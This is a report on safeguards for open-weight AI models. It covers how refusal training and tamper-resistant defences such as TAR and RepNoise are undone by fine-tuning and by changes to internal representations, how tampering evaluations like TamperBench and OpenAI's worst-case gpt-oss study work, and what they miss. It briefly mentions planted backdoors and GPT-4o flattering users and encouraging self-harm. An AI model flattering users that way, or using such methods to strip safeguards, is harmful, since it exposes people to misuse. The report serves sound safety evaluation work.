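# Safeguards for open-weight AI models: which can be validated and which remain intractable

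## What releasing the weights changes, and what it means to validate a safeguard

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to input. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of them. Training is long and expensive, but the finished weights can be copied like any other large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own or rented machines, whether or not the developer approves. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stays on servers the developer controls, and customers can only send it requests and receive answers.

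"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that open source traditionally includes code and data, while many developers who call a model open withhold one or both. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and retrain a model. But it can make a safeguard much harder to check, because outsiders who never see the training data have to rely on the developer's description of it.

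A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when a developer trains it on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), largely from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of data, to turn a raw predictor of text into an assistant. They also use fine-tuning for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training does not remove what the model learned earlier, so a model that declines to explain how a nerve agent works may still hold the same chemistry in its weights.

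Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it further, so they can remove its refusals by the same process that put them in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that refusal training is often easy to reverse with access to the weights. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, it met almost no resistance. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past those refusals with little effort.

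### What release changes

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up several kinds of control at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a survey by 22 researchers from universities, companies and AISI, describes the controls that are lost.

External safeguards are the easiest to remove. They are filters or monitors that run beside the model and are not part of its weights. On a typical closed service, a classifier (a program that recognises a given kind of content) checks each request before it reaches the model, another checks the answer, and either can block the exchange. A developer can publish the same filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filters too, and Casper and colleagues call disabling them trivial.

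Anyone can also change the model itself. Tampering is any change to the weights or internal activations that weakens a safeguard. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Closed models are also exposed to some tampering, since several published demonstrations used the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. Those developers can at least inspect the training data and refuse a customer.

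Some tampering is accidental. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model for their own purposes, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes might therefore weaken the model's refusals without knowing it.

The sharpest contrast with closed models is that a developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model then in wide use. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight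 models. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have taken down its own page and published a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working as before.

AISI's 2025 overview, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, notes that halting downloads can still slow a released model's spread, and that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Both measures work best on people who don't want the model's fault, because someone who downloaded the model for that fault has no reason to switch.

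Developers who release weights lose central monitoring for the same reason that they lose the ability to recall a model. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has only the licence, which is hard to enforce against people the developer cannot see. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence forbade it. Researchers also struggle to find out how many people use an open-weight model and for what, which makes it hard to weigh its harms against its benefits. Özcan and colleagues observed in mid-2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet come to light, and they warned against taking this as evidence of safety. That seems right, because a lack of reports is weak evidence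 of either safety or harm when nobody can monitor use.

Finally, many parties modify an open model after its release. They fine-tune it, compress it, combine it with other models and pass on the result, often across several jurisdictions. By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. Any of these parties can weaken a safeguard or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and the more parties are involved, the harder it is to establish who is responsible for any harm. The developer's own testing is also less useful, because a model that causes harm may have been modified many times since the developer tested it.

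These losses come from the same properties that make open weights attractive. According to AISI, an organisation can host an open-weight model privately without sending data to a provider, adapt it to a task, pay only for the computing, and build on a base that no supplier can alter or discontinue. Some safety research also needs the weights, and the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. But the same fact that stops a supplier from changing the model underneath a company's product also rules out a recall, so no release can offer that benefit and still allow a recall.

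The stakes rise as models become more capable, and open models trail closed ones by months. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index of many benchmarks. On hacking tasks alone, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for the previous year's models. Later estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on hacking in October, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a lag of 93 days on general capability for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. These figures use different measures, so they do not show a trend. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking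 ability that two closed models made in April 2026. If they do, abilities that filters and account checks now restrict will be available without either.

### What external safeguards are still good for

According to AISI, filters are still useful after a model's weights are released. They protect against accidental harm, where the user never wanted the dangerous or abusive output. They stop some unsophisticated misuse by people who would not go beyond the default set-up. Other developers can also build them into their products.

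The last of these probably reaches the most people. Most users of an open-weight model never touch its weights; they use it through an application that a company runs. That company controls access to its own copy, so it can filter, monitor and ban much as a closed developer can. But once the weights are released, the developer can no longer impose these measures on everyone. An external safeguard on an open model therefore protects when the party running the model wants it to. Testing the filter's error rate gives a fair idea of how well it works in that case, but not of what happens when that party intends to misuse the model. Any protection against such a person has to come from the weights themselves, or from a decision the developer makes before publishing them.

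### What counts as a validated claim

A testable claim about a safeguard in the weights, unlike "this model is safe", has this form: a named class of attacker, with a stated budget, cannot push the model's harmful capability above a stated level while the model stays useful. Each part rules out a way the claim could be true but worthless.

The class of attacker determines which kinds of modification the claim covers. Most research on tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by modifying the model, has dealt with fine-tuning. People can also alter a model by removing parts of it, merging it with another model or intervening on its internal activations. Evidence about fine-tuning does not establish whether a safeguard withstands these other modifications.

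The attacker's budget covers training steps, data, computing, money and skill. A budget stated only in steps can mislead, because readers need to know how much money and skill those steps require to tell whom the safeguard would stop. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for suitable training data would slow an attacker down.

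The test can show only whether the modified model reaches a given level of harmful capability. Choosing that level is a judgement that depends on facts outside the test. A developer might base it on what a human expert can do, or on what other downloadable models already offer, as OpenAI partly did when it studied gpt-oss before release.

An attack should count only if it leaves the model useful, because an attacker who removes a safeguard and is left with a model that produces gibberish has gained nothing. The developer's safeguarded model has to be useful too, since nobody would want a model that resists misuse under any attack budget only because it can do very little.

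Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer claims nobody with 1,000 dollars and publicly available data can fine-tune the model to answer more than 40 per cent of a set of questions on dangerous biology while keeping nine tenths of its general ability. If one team spends 600 dollars, reaches 55 per cent and leaves general ability intact, the claim is false, however many other teams fail. If ten teams try and all fail, an eleventh might still succeed, because the claim covers every attack within the budget and the teams tried only ten.

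More testing narrows this gap but does not close it. Even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length, training algorithm and settings, and Casper and colleagues judge that trying every combination would take too much computing. No one yet has a general account of which attacks testers must try and which duplicate others, so testers cannot safely assume that a safeguard that withstood the attacks they ran would also withstand the ones they skipped. Safeguards that looked robust against some kinds of tampering have failed against others.

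A one per cent failure rate is less reassuring for a safeguard than for a light bulb, because attackers do not choose their methods at random. If one method in a hundred works, people who want it will look for it, and whoever finds it can publish the modified model. An unskilled person with no budget can then download it. A claim that a safeguard stops unskilled attackers therefore also assumes that no skilled attacker has shared their work.

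Release also means the developer can no longer update the safeguard, while attack methods keep improving. When someone breaks a closed model's safeguard, the developer can patch it, but a break found after an open model's release can only inform the next release. Testing before release, with a margin for methods not yet invented, therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, but it is rare. Casper and colleagues knew of one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. Openness does make checking easier after release, since anyone with enough computing power can attempt an independent test, meaning one by people other than the safeguard's designers, without permission.

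### Three senses of "intractable"

Researchers and policymakers sometimes call the protection of open-weight models intractable, and the word can mean quite different things.

"Intractable" can mean impossible. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues state. In the limiting case, an attacker with unlimited data and computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch and would not need the released one. No discovery will change that, so a safeguard can at most make harmful retraining onerous. A claim that a safeguard works should therefore specify the attacker's budget. Whether a safeguard can stop someone with a few thousand dollars and moderate skill is an empirical question, which the impossibility does little to answer.

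"Intractable" can mean that a method takes too much computation at present scale. Examples are exhaustive testing and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. In principle, a developer could publish an encrypted model and keep sole control over encrypting the inputs, so that nobody could use the model without going through the developer. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion, more than a thousand times as many. Since the idea exists and the obstacle is the amount of computation, cheaper computing or better algorithms could change what is practical.

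"Intractable" can also mean that nobody has a method. A model that has never learned a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. The provider of a closed model can watch for this and intervene. An open-weight model would need a built-in safeguard that blocks such use and survives tampering. Casper and colleagues describe that problem as unaddressed, and list it as an open challenge rather than an impossibility. Without a candidate to test, nobody can yet state how much tampering such a safeguard would withstand or work on reducing its drawbacks.

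## How a safeguard is tested against modification

In a tampering evaluation, testers modify a model as an attacker would. They make many modified copies within a stated budget and measure each copy's general ability and how fully it helps with harmful requests. They then report the harmfulness of the worst copy that is still useful.

Testers make several choices, each of which can change the result. They decide which classes of attack to run, how large a budget to grant, and which settings to use for each class. An attack that fails under one combination of settings may succeed under another, so a careful tester tries many. Testers also decide how to score harmfulness and usefulness, and how much usefulness an attacker would be willing to give up.

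### Worst-case harmfulness

These choices fit into one expression. The worst-case harmfulness of a released model $M$ is

$$H^{*}(M)=\max_{a\in A,\;\theta\in\Theta_a(B)} H(M_{a,\theta})\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(M_{a,\theta})\ge(1-\delta)\,U(M)$$

$A$ is the set of attack classes, and $a$ is one of them. $B$ is the attacker's budget, $\Theta_a(B)$ is the set of all combinations of settings for class $a$ that fit within that budget, and $\theta$ is one such combination. An attack of class $a$ with settings $\theta$ produces the modified model $M_{a,\theta}$, which has harmfulness score $H$ and usefulness score $U$. $\delta$ is the largest share of usefulness that the attacker will give up. With $\delta=0.1$, a modified model counts only if it keeps at least 90% of the original model's usefulness.

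Testers can try only a finite set $S$ of the attacks and settings within the budget, and they report

$$\hat H(M)=\max_{(a,\theta)\in S} H(M_{a,\theta})\;\le\;H^{*}(M)$$

under the same condition on usefulness. Every attack in $S$ is also a candidate for the true maximum, and adding candidates can raise a maximum but never lower it. The reported figure is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. Measurement error muddies this slightly, since real scores come from a limited number of test questions and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

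Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that testing a model with prompts alone also gives only a lower bound, since there are more possible 20-token inputs than particles in the known universe. They borrow a remedy from structural engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times its expected load. They used fine-tuning as the overload test for prompts, and it generally drew out more suppressed knowledge than the best of five prompt attacks. Someone testing resistance to tampering has no stronger class of attack to use, and can add a safety margin only by giving the attacker a larger budget.

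Suppose a model has a usefulness score of 0.50 and the testers set $\delta$ at 0.1. A modified copy must then score at least 0.45 to meet the condition on usefulness. The testers produce four modified copies.

| Modified copy | Harmfulness | Usefulness | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.49 | Yes |
| B | 0.78 | 0.46 | Yes |
| C | 0.84 | 0.42 | No |
| D | 0.95 | 0.15 | No |

The testers report 0.78, from copy B. Copy D has the highest harmfulness score because it agrees to everything and answers at length, but it doesn't count because it has lost most of its ability, and its answers are probably worthless. Copy C misses the limit more narrowly. With a limit of 20 per cent, it would count and the result would be 0.84, so a reader needs to know the limit as well as the score. If the testers had stopped after copy A, they would have reported 0.31, and the model would have looked quite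 resistant.

### How early evaluations misled

Something like that last mistake happened in the first evaluations of safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in December 2024) re-tested two such safeguards, using only the kinds of attack that their designers claimed they could withstand. The two were RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise, and TAR, which is meant to remove weapons-related knowledge and make the removal hard to reverse. Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, had presented it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) as the first method to withstand their adversarial testing, which involved 28 simulated attackers and up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

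The first problem was that the original tests did not show how much the results could vary by chance. Fine-tuning normally has a random element, which the original RepNoise test had switched off. Qi and colleagues switched it back on and ran the same attacks five times. At two of the settings, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one that had never had the safeguard. They also repeated three attacks on TAR that its designers had reported as failures or partial successes. TAR had lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons to 25 per cent, the level of guessing. Each of the three attacks raised the score above 60 per cent, close to its level before the safeguard, in at least one of the five runs. The published figures lay within the range of these runs, so the designers had reported their results accurately, but they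 had not repeated the attacks often enough to see how badly the safeguard could fail.

Small technical differences also mattered. The same attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training program with a widely used one, and slight changes to the settings made some of the attacks even more reliable.

The standard test also missed knowledge that the first version of TAR still had. Changing the format of the questions and how the answers were read raised the score from 25 per cent to above 45, without any modification to the model. A second version fixed this fault, but it also refused harmless biology questions and did worse when tested on a wider range of tasks than its designers had used.

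Tamirisa and colleagues reported the average result over their 28 attackers as TAR's main score. Twenty of the 28 used the same method on the same data with different settings. One form of fine-tuning that needs less computation largely broke the safeguard, as the designers had found, but only two of the 28 attackers used it, so it hardly moved the average. If, for example, 26 attackers scored 0.1 and two scored 0.9, the mean would be 0.16 and the maximum 0.9. The maximum is the figure that matters for security, because an attacker can pick the method that works.

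Qi and colleagues compared such safeguards to safes rather than dismissing them as worthless. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They asked designers to state just as plainly which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand, to repeat attacks, to measure usefulness broadly, and to test against attacks tailored to the particular defence.

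Designers often report that their safeguards resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Independent testers have confirmed much less resistance, which Casper and colleagues put at around several hundred steps at best.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) corrects several of these faults. The benchmark has a public toolkit and applies the same attacks, search and scoring to every model. It varies the prompt format during the search and reports the maximum as well as an average.

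The tests covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which have been pretrained but have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Other researchers had made five of the models by hardening one Llama model against attack.

The testers evaluated each model against nine tampering threats. In two, they fine-tuned the model on harmless text to represent a well-meaning user who weakens a safeguard by accident. In six, they fine-tuned it using harmful examples. The ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and fine-tuning threat, an automated search ran 40 trials, using earlier results to choose later settings, for a total of 6,720 trials. No trial ran for more than about a thousand training steps, which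 is a modest amount of training.

Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that comes with a language model to grade the answers. The grader scores each answer between 0 and 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is. To measure usefulness, they used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects and has up to ten options per question. They discarded any modified model that had lost more than 10 per cent of its original MMLU-Pro score, then selected the most harmful of the rest.

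All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One variant of harmful fine-tuning was the most damaging threat for 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker could have done nearly as much damage without the best method. Altering internal representations had comparatively little effect on the larger models in this group.

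Without the limit on lost usefulness, the search sometimes chose a badly damaged model. One modified version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro while its harmfulness score rose. Relaxing the limit from 10 to 20 per cent also raised harmfulness scores, most sharply for two of the smaller Qwen models.

Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised harmfulness, though much less. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmfulness averaged 0.35 across the two harmless threats. The search picked the most harmful of up to 40 results, so a typical user would probably do less damage than this figure suggests. The typical result is arguably more useful for assessing accidents, since users who cause them aren't looking for the most harmful result.

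Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two larger models, with 30 trials for each attack, and the models' size did not protect them. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, against 0.83 for its smaller counterpart. A second attack, tested only on Qwen, gave 0.88 for the larger model and 0.89 for the smaller one.

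### What this establishes about refusal training

Refusal training, as developers now practise it, does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model. Testers needed only one successful attack on each model to show this, and they found one every time within a small budget. The scores are lower bounds, so a more thorough search could not have made the models look safer.

A comparison with base models shows that little of the later training survives malicious tampering. After tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base version both refused about 10 per cent of harmful requests on average. The Instruct version scored slightly higher for harmfulness, apparently because it followed instructions better and gave fuller answers. In the Qwen family, the models with later training were somewhat less harmful than their base versions. In the 4-billion-weight pair, the model with later training averaged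 0.76 for harmfulness and the base model 0.84, but their worst cases were 0.85 and 0.89, a gap that would make little difference to an attacker.

The evidence is limited because the largest model in these tests had 70 billion weights, and the most capable open-weight models are larger. However, AISI's testers had little trouble with DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals, which suggests that the largest models are no different. Refusal training is still worth having for people who use a model as released, but fair tests have shown that it does not withstand deliberate modification, and more tests of the same kind would add little.

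### Results for defended models

TamperBench included five Llama models with defences meant to make refusals harder to remove, and only two, those using CRL and TAR, improved on the undefended model. CRL, which groups a model's internal representations of harmful requests together, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference against malicious attacks. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious tampering, the TAR model refused 38 per cent of harmful requests on average, against 10 per cent for the undefended model.

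TAR's improvement came with a large drop in general performance. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the drop was a failure to answer in the requested form, but the model still scored only 24 per cent under a more lenient grader. This also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because Hossain and colleagues measured each loss of usefulness against the model that the attacker started from. An attacked version of TAR could therefore stay within the limit with an MMLU-Pro score of around 16 per cent, and a model that weak may not be much use to an attacker, whatever its harmfulness score. For defended models, a limit set against the original, undefended model would be more informative.

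The team then built 21 more defended models by applying seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended figure on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, and attacks still produced average harmfulness scores of 0.70 or more. The damage from CTRL may be due to the set-up, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did just as much.

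Results were better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps on data of which only 2 per cent was harmful, and tuned two of the defences for it. One of these, Booster, aims to reduce the effect of each step of harmful fine-tuning. It cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. After a full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences.

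Some evidence therefore supports the claim that Booster protects Qwen3-8B against brief fine-tuning on slightly contaminated data. That protection might be useful to a company whose own data contain a little harmful material, but it does nothing to stop someone who sets out to remove the safeguard.

### What the scores leave out

Both main measures are indirect. StrongREJECT's grader gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing, but nobody checks that the instructions would work, so a confident wrong answer can score well. MMLU-Pro measures general knowledge and reasoning. When a modified model lost 10 per cent or more on it, the model lost as much on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. MMLU-Pro results were unrelated to results on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A modified model could therefore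 pass the usefulness limit after losing the biology skill an attacker wanted, or fail the limit and still have that skill.

The choice of grader also affects the scores. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average malicious score of 0.85 with the main grader and 0.76 with a second StrongREJECT grader, a small model that runs locally. The hardened TAR model scored 0.41 with the second grader. The overall pattern held, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it.

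Small models can look safer than they are. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had a lower average score than Qwen3-8B-Base (0.76 against 0.84). The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model gave worse answers. A developer who compared only the scores might mistake the smaller model's lack of ability for the effect of a safeguard.

Another limitation is that the search optimised for harmfulness alone and applied the usefulness limit only afterwards, so it could use up trials on models that were bound to fail the limit. Optimising for both at once might find more harmful models that pass. No search was run for the threat to internal representations, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run, and the lack of a search may partly explain that threat's mild results. In a separate experiment, giving the attack a larger set of harmful examples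 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Chance can also decide whether a borderline model meets the usefulness limit, because the limit allows a loss of 4.5 percentage points and the sampling error is about two points at a score of 45 per cent on 560 questions.

None of this changes the conclusion about refusal training, since the attacks succeeded by a wide margin. It will matter more once a safeguard appears to hold, because the main evidence will then be the thoroughness of the search. TamperBench uses the same attacks on every defence, so independent testers still have to follow Qi and colleagues' advice to tailor attacks to the particular defence.

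### Which attacks are redundant

If some attacks always succeed and fail together, testers could run one of them and use the effort saved to try others. The best evidence so far comes from Che and colleagues, who ran 11 attacks, five with prompts and six by tampering, on 65 versions of a Llama model that had been trained to lose dangerous biology knowledge. Three underlying factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the attacks' success across the versions, and attacks of a similar type tended to cluster together. The main factor separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on adversarial data from all the other attacks.

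This suggests that a few well-chosen attacks could stand in for many. But all the versions came from one model with 8 billion weights, and all the attacks targeted one subject. Even in a broader study, the success of two attacks can rise and fall together across many models while one is consistently stronger, and dropping the stronger one would lower the reported maximum. The remaining 11 per cent of the variation could also include the one defence that an unusual attack breaks. For now, testers can use clustering to decide which attacks to try first, but not to justify leaving any out.

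### What an attack costs

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for the budget $B$. They count steps, tokens or examples, and sometimes computing, and these units don't convert neatly. A training step on a model with 70 billion weights takes roughly nine times as much computing as a step of the same size on one with 8 billion, so resistance to 500 steps can represent very different amounts of computing for the two models.

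Two recent proposals measure the effort required for attacks that use prompts. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures it in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The effort needed to breach a model varied up to about fivefold with the category of harm, a difference that a simple count of attempts can hide. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures it in dollars, roughly by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of attempts it takes to find a prompt that works reliably. The estimate depends on how the attacker spends the money. A sensible attacker saves money by trying each candidate prompt on a few samples before paying for a full test, rather than testing every candidate in full.

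The cost of tampering could be measured in dollars or in computing operations. Dollars are easy to understand, but the figure changes with the price of computing. Counting operations avoids this but leaves out the data an attacker must obtain and the skill to use it, which may be the larger obstacle for an amateur. The cost also differs between the first attacker and later ones. In TamperBench, the worst result came from up to 40 trials, so the first attacker may need to pay for many attempts. If that attacker publishes the settings, the next one pays for a single run, and if the attacker publishes the modified model, everyone else only has to download it. Anyone estimating the cost should state which of these people the estimate describes.

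### Changes other than fine-tuning

An attacker may have options that take fewer resources than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* examines three open-weight models, including one made safer during pretraining and one with a safeguard meant to make it break down under harmful fine-tuning. The tests changed only the models' prompts and internal representations, which requires no training. Harmful responses increased substantially, even where the safeguard was designed to resist fine-tuning. The authors recommend testing prompts, representations and weights before release.

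Covering more kinds of change enlarges $A$ in the formula, which can only raise the worst case or leave it unchanged. Many other changes could be included. Casper and colleagues name quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, and distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one. Many people use both for ordinary reasons, so both could also weaken a safeguard by accident. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has yet studied these changes as deliberate attacks on models with tamper-resistant training.

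No existing toolkit covers the whole range. Besides TamperBench, there is *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which compares a model's dangerous capabilities before and after its safeguards are removed. The paper found no sign in public documents that the leading developers of open-weight models were running comprehensive tests of this kind, and noted that Meta generally published no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

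## Estimating the worst case before release

Removing refusal training takes only a modest budget, so a developer can assume that someone will do it and can measure what the model could do afterward. This measurement estimates worst-case capability, the most dangerous performance testers can get from a model by modifying it. Attackers in TamperBench only had to make a model answer harmful requests, but these testers also try to make the model better at the dangerous task, because anyone with the weights could do the same.

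### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI published the best-known test of this kind in August 2025, along with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually estimated the harm from an open-weight release by how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the model as released. To estimate the worst case, they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks the risk of AI systems improving themselves, but the team left it out because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

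The team simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time, or about 4 million dollars' worth at an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour. The simulated attacker could spend a similar sum just on modifying the model.

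The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, and ran on the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One part rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. The rest aimed to improve the model's skills in each domain. OpenAI did not release the modified weights.

The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. No benchmark measures that directly, so the team compared the modified models with human experts where it could, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High in both domains.

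### What the modified models could do

In biology, the fine-tuned model did well on written questions about dangerous subjects and poorly at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

| Biology test | Human comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on specialists' unwritten knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below |
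| Faults in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model equipped with web search. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer tasks. According to OpenAI, SecureBio judged the model less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough.

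Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, the model's score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed 3 points below o3's. No model completed an attack unaided on any of the five emulated computer networks the team tried. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there was no hidden ability for the training to uncover. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking.

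Other ways of getting more out of the model added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

### From the scores to a release decision

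OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain, even after this training. That conclusion depends on the modified model being no more capable than o3 overall, and on o3 being below High. The study tested the first claim and took the second from OpenAI's earlier assessment. It is unclear how far below the threshold o3 was, but the gap may not have been large, since OpenAI had started to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology the month before.

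The second part of the case was that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results were one factor in the decision to release, along with likely threats and available safeguards.

Outside reviewers examined the method while OpenAI could still change it: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the data and methods, and an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. In response, OpenAI strengthened the simulated attack by training the model on more material about faulty laboratory procedures. It also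 improved the measurements by writing a new test with procedures that were not online and replacing an outdated virology test. But OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and made the final decision.

### What a test before release leaves out

Like the tampering results, these scores are lower bounds. The large budget makes them more convincing than scores from a quick attack, but they measure only what the team could do in mid-2025. The software around a released model keeps improving, even though the model's weights stay the same. Wallace and colleagues gave the model basic tools, and they cite studies in which results improved with more elaborate software that tracks progress and divides work among several copies of a model. The hacking failures look worrying because better software might well correct poor time management and clumsy use of tools. The team also did not try further pretraining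 on the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

An attacker might also combine models, using a closed model for the parts of a task that look harmless and the open model for the parts that the closed one refuses. The reviewers recommended calculating how well such a pair would do. OpenAI declined because its closed models hardly ever refused the mostly harmless questions it used as stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair reason not to run the calculation, but it also means that those questions cannot measure this risk. Wallace and colleagues partly covered the risk by using a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model. This comparison is now out of date, since an attacker can pair gpt-oss with closed models much stronger than o3.

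These omissions matter more for open models because nobody can undo their release, so the same test result justifies less confidence than it would for a closed model. Suppose the danger threshold is 70 points, a model reaches 60 after the best available fine-tuning, and better tools add 5 points a year. The model passes today but reaches the threshold in two years. A developer would need to compare the threshold with the highest score the model is likely to reach while people still use it. Nobody can reliably forecast that score, so the size of the safety margin is a judgement.

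### Full-access audits

In a full-access audit, outside testers work directly with the weights, so they can fine-tune the model and examine or change its internal activations. In input-output testing, they can only send requests and read the answers. AISI considers input-output tests useful but notes that auditors cannot use them to assess the risks from a modified model. Its technical staff regard full-access audits and curating training data as two of the most important measures for open-weight models.

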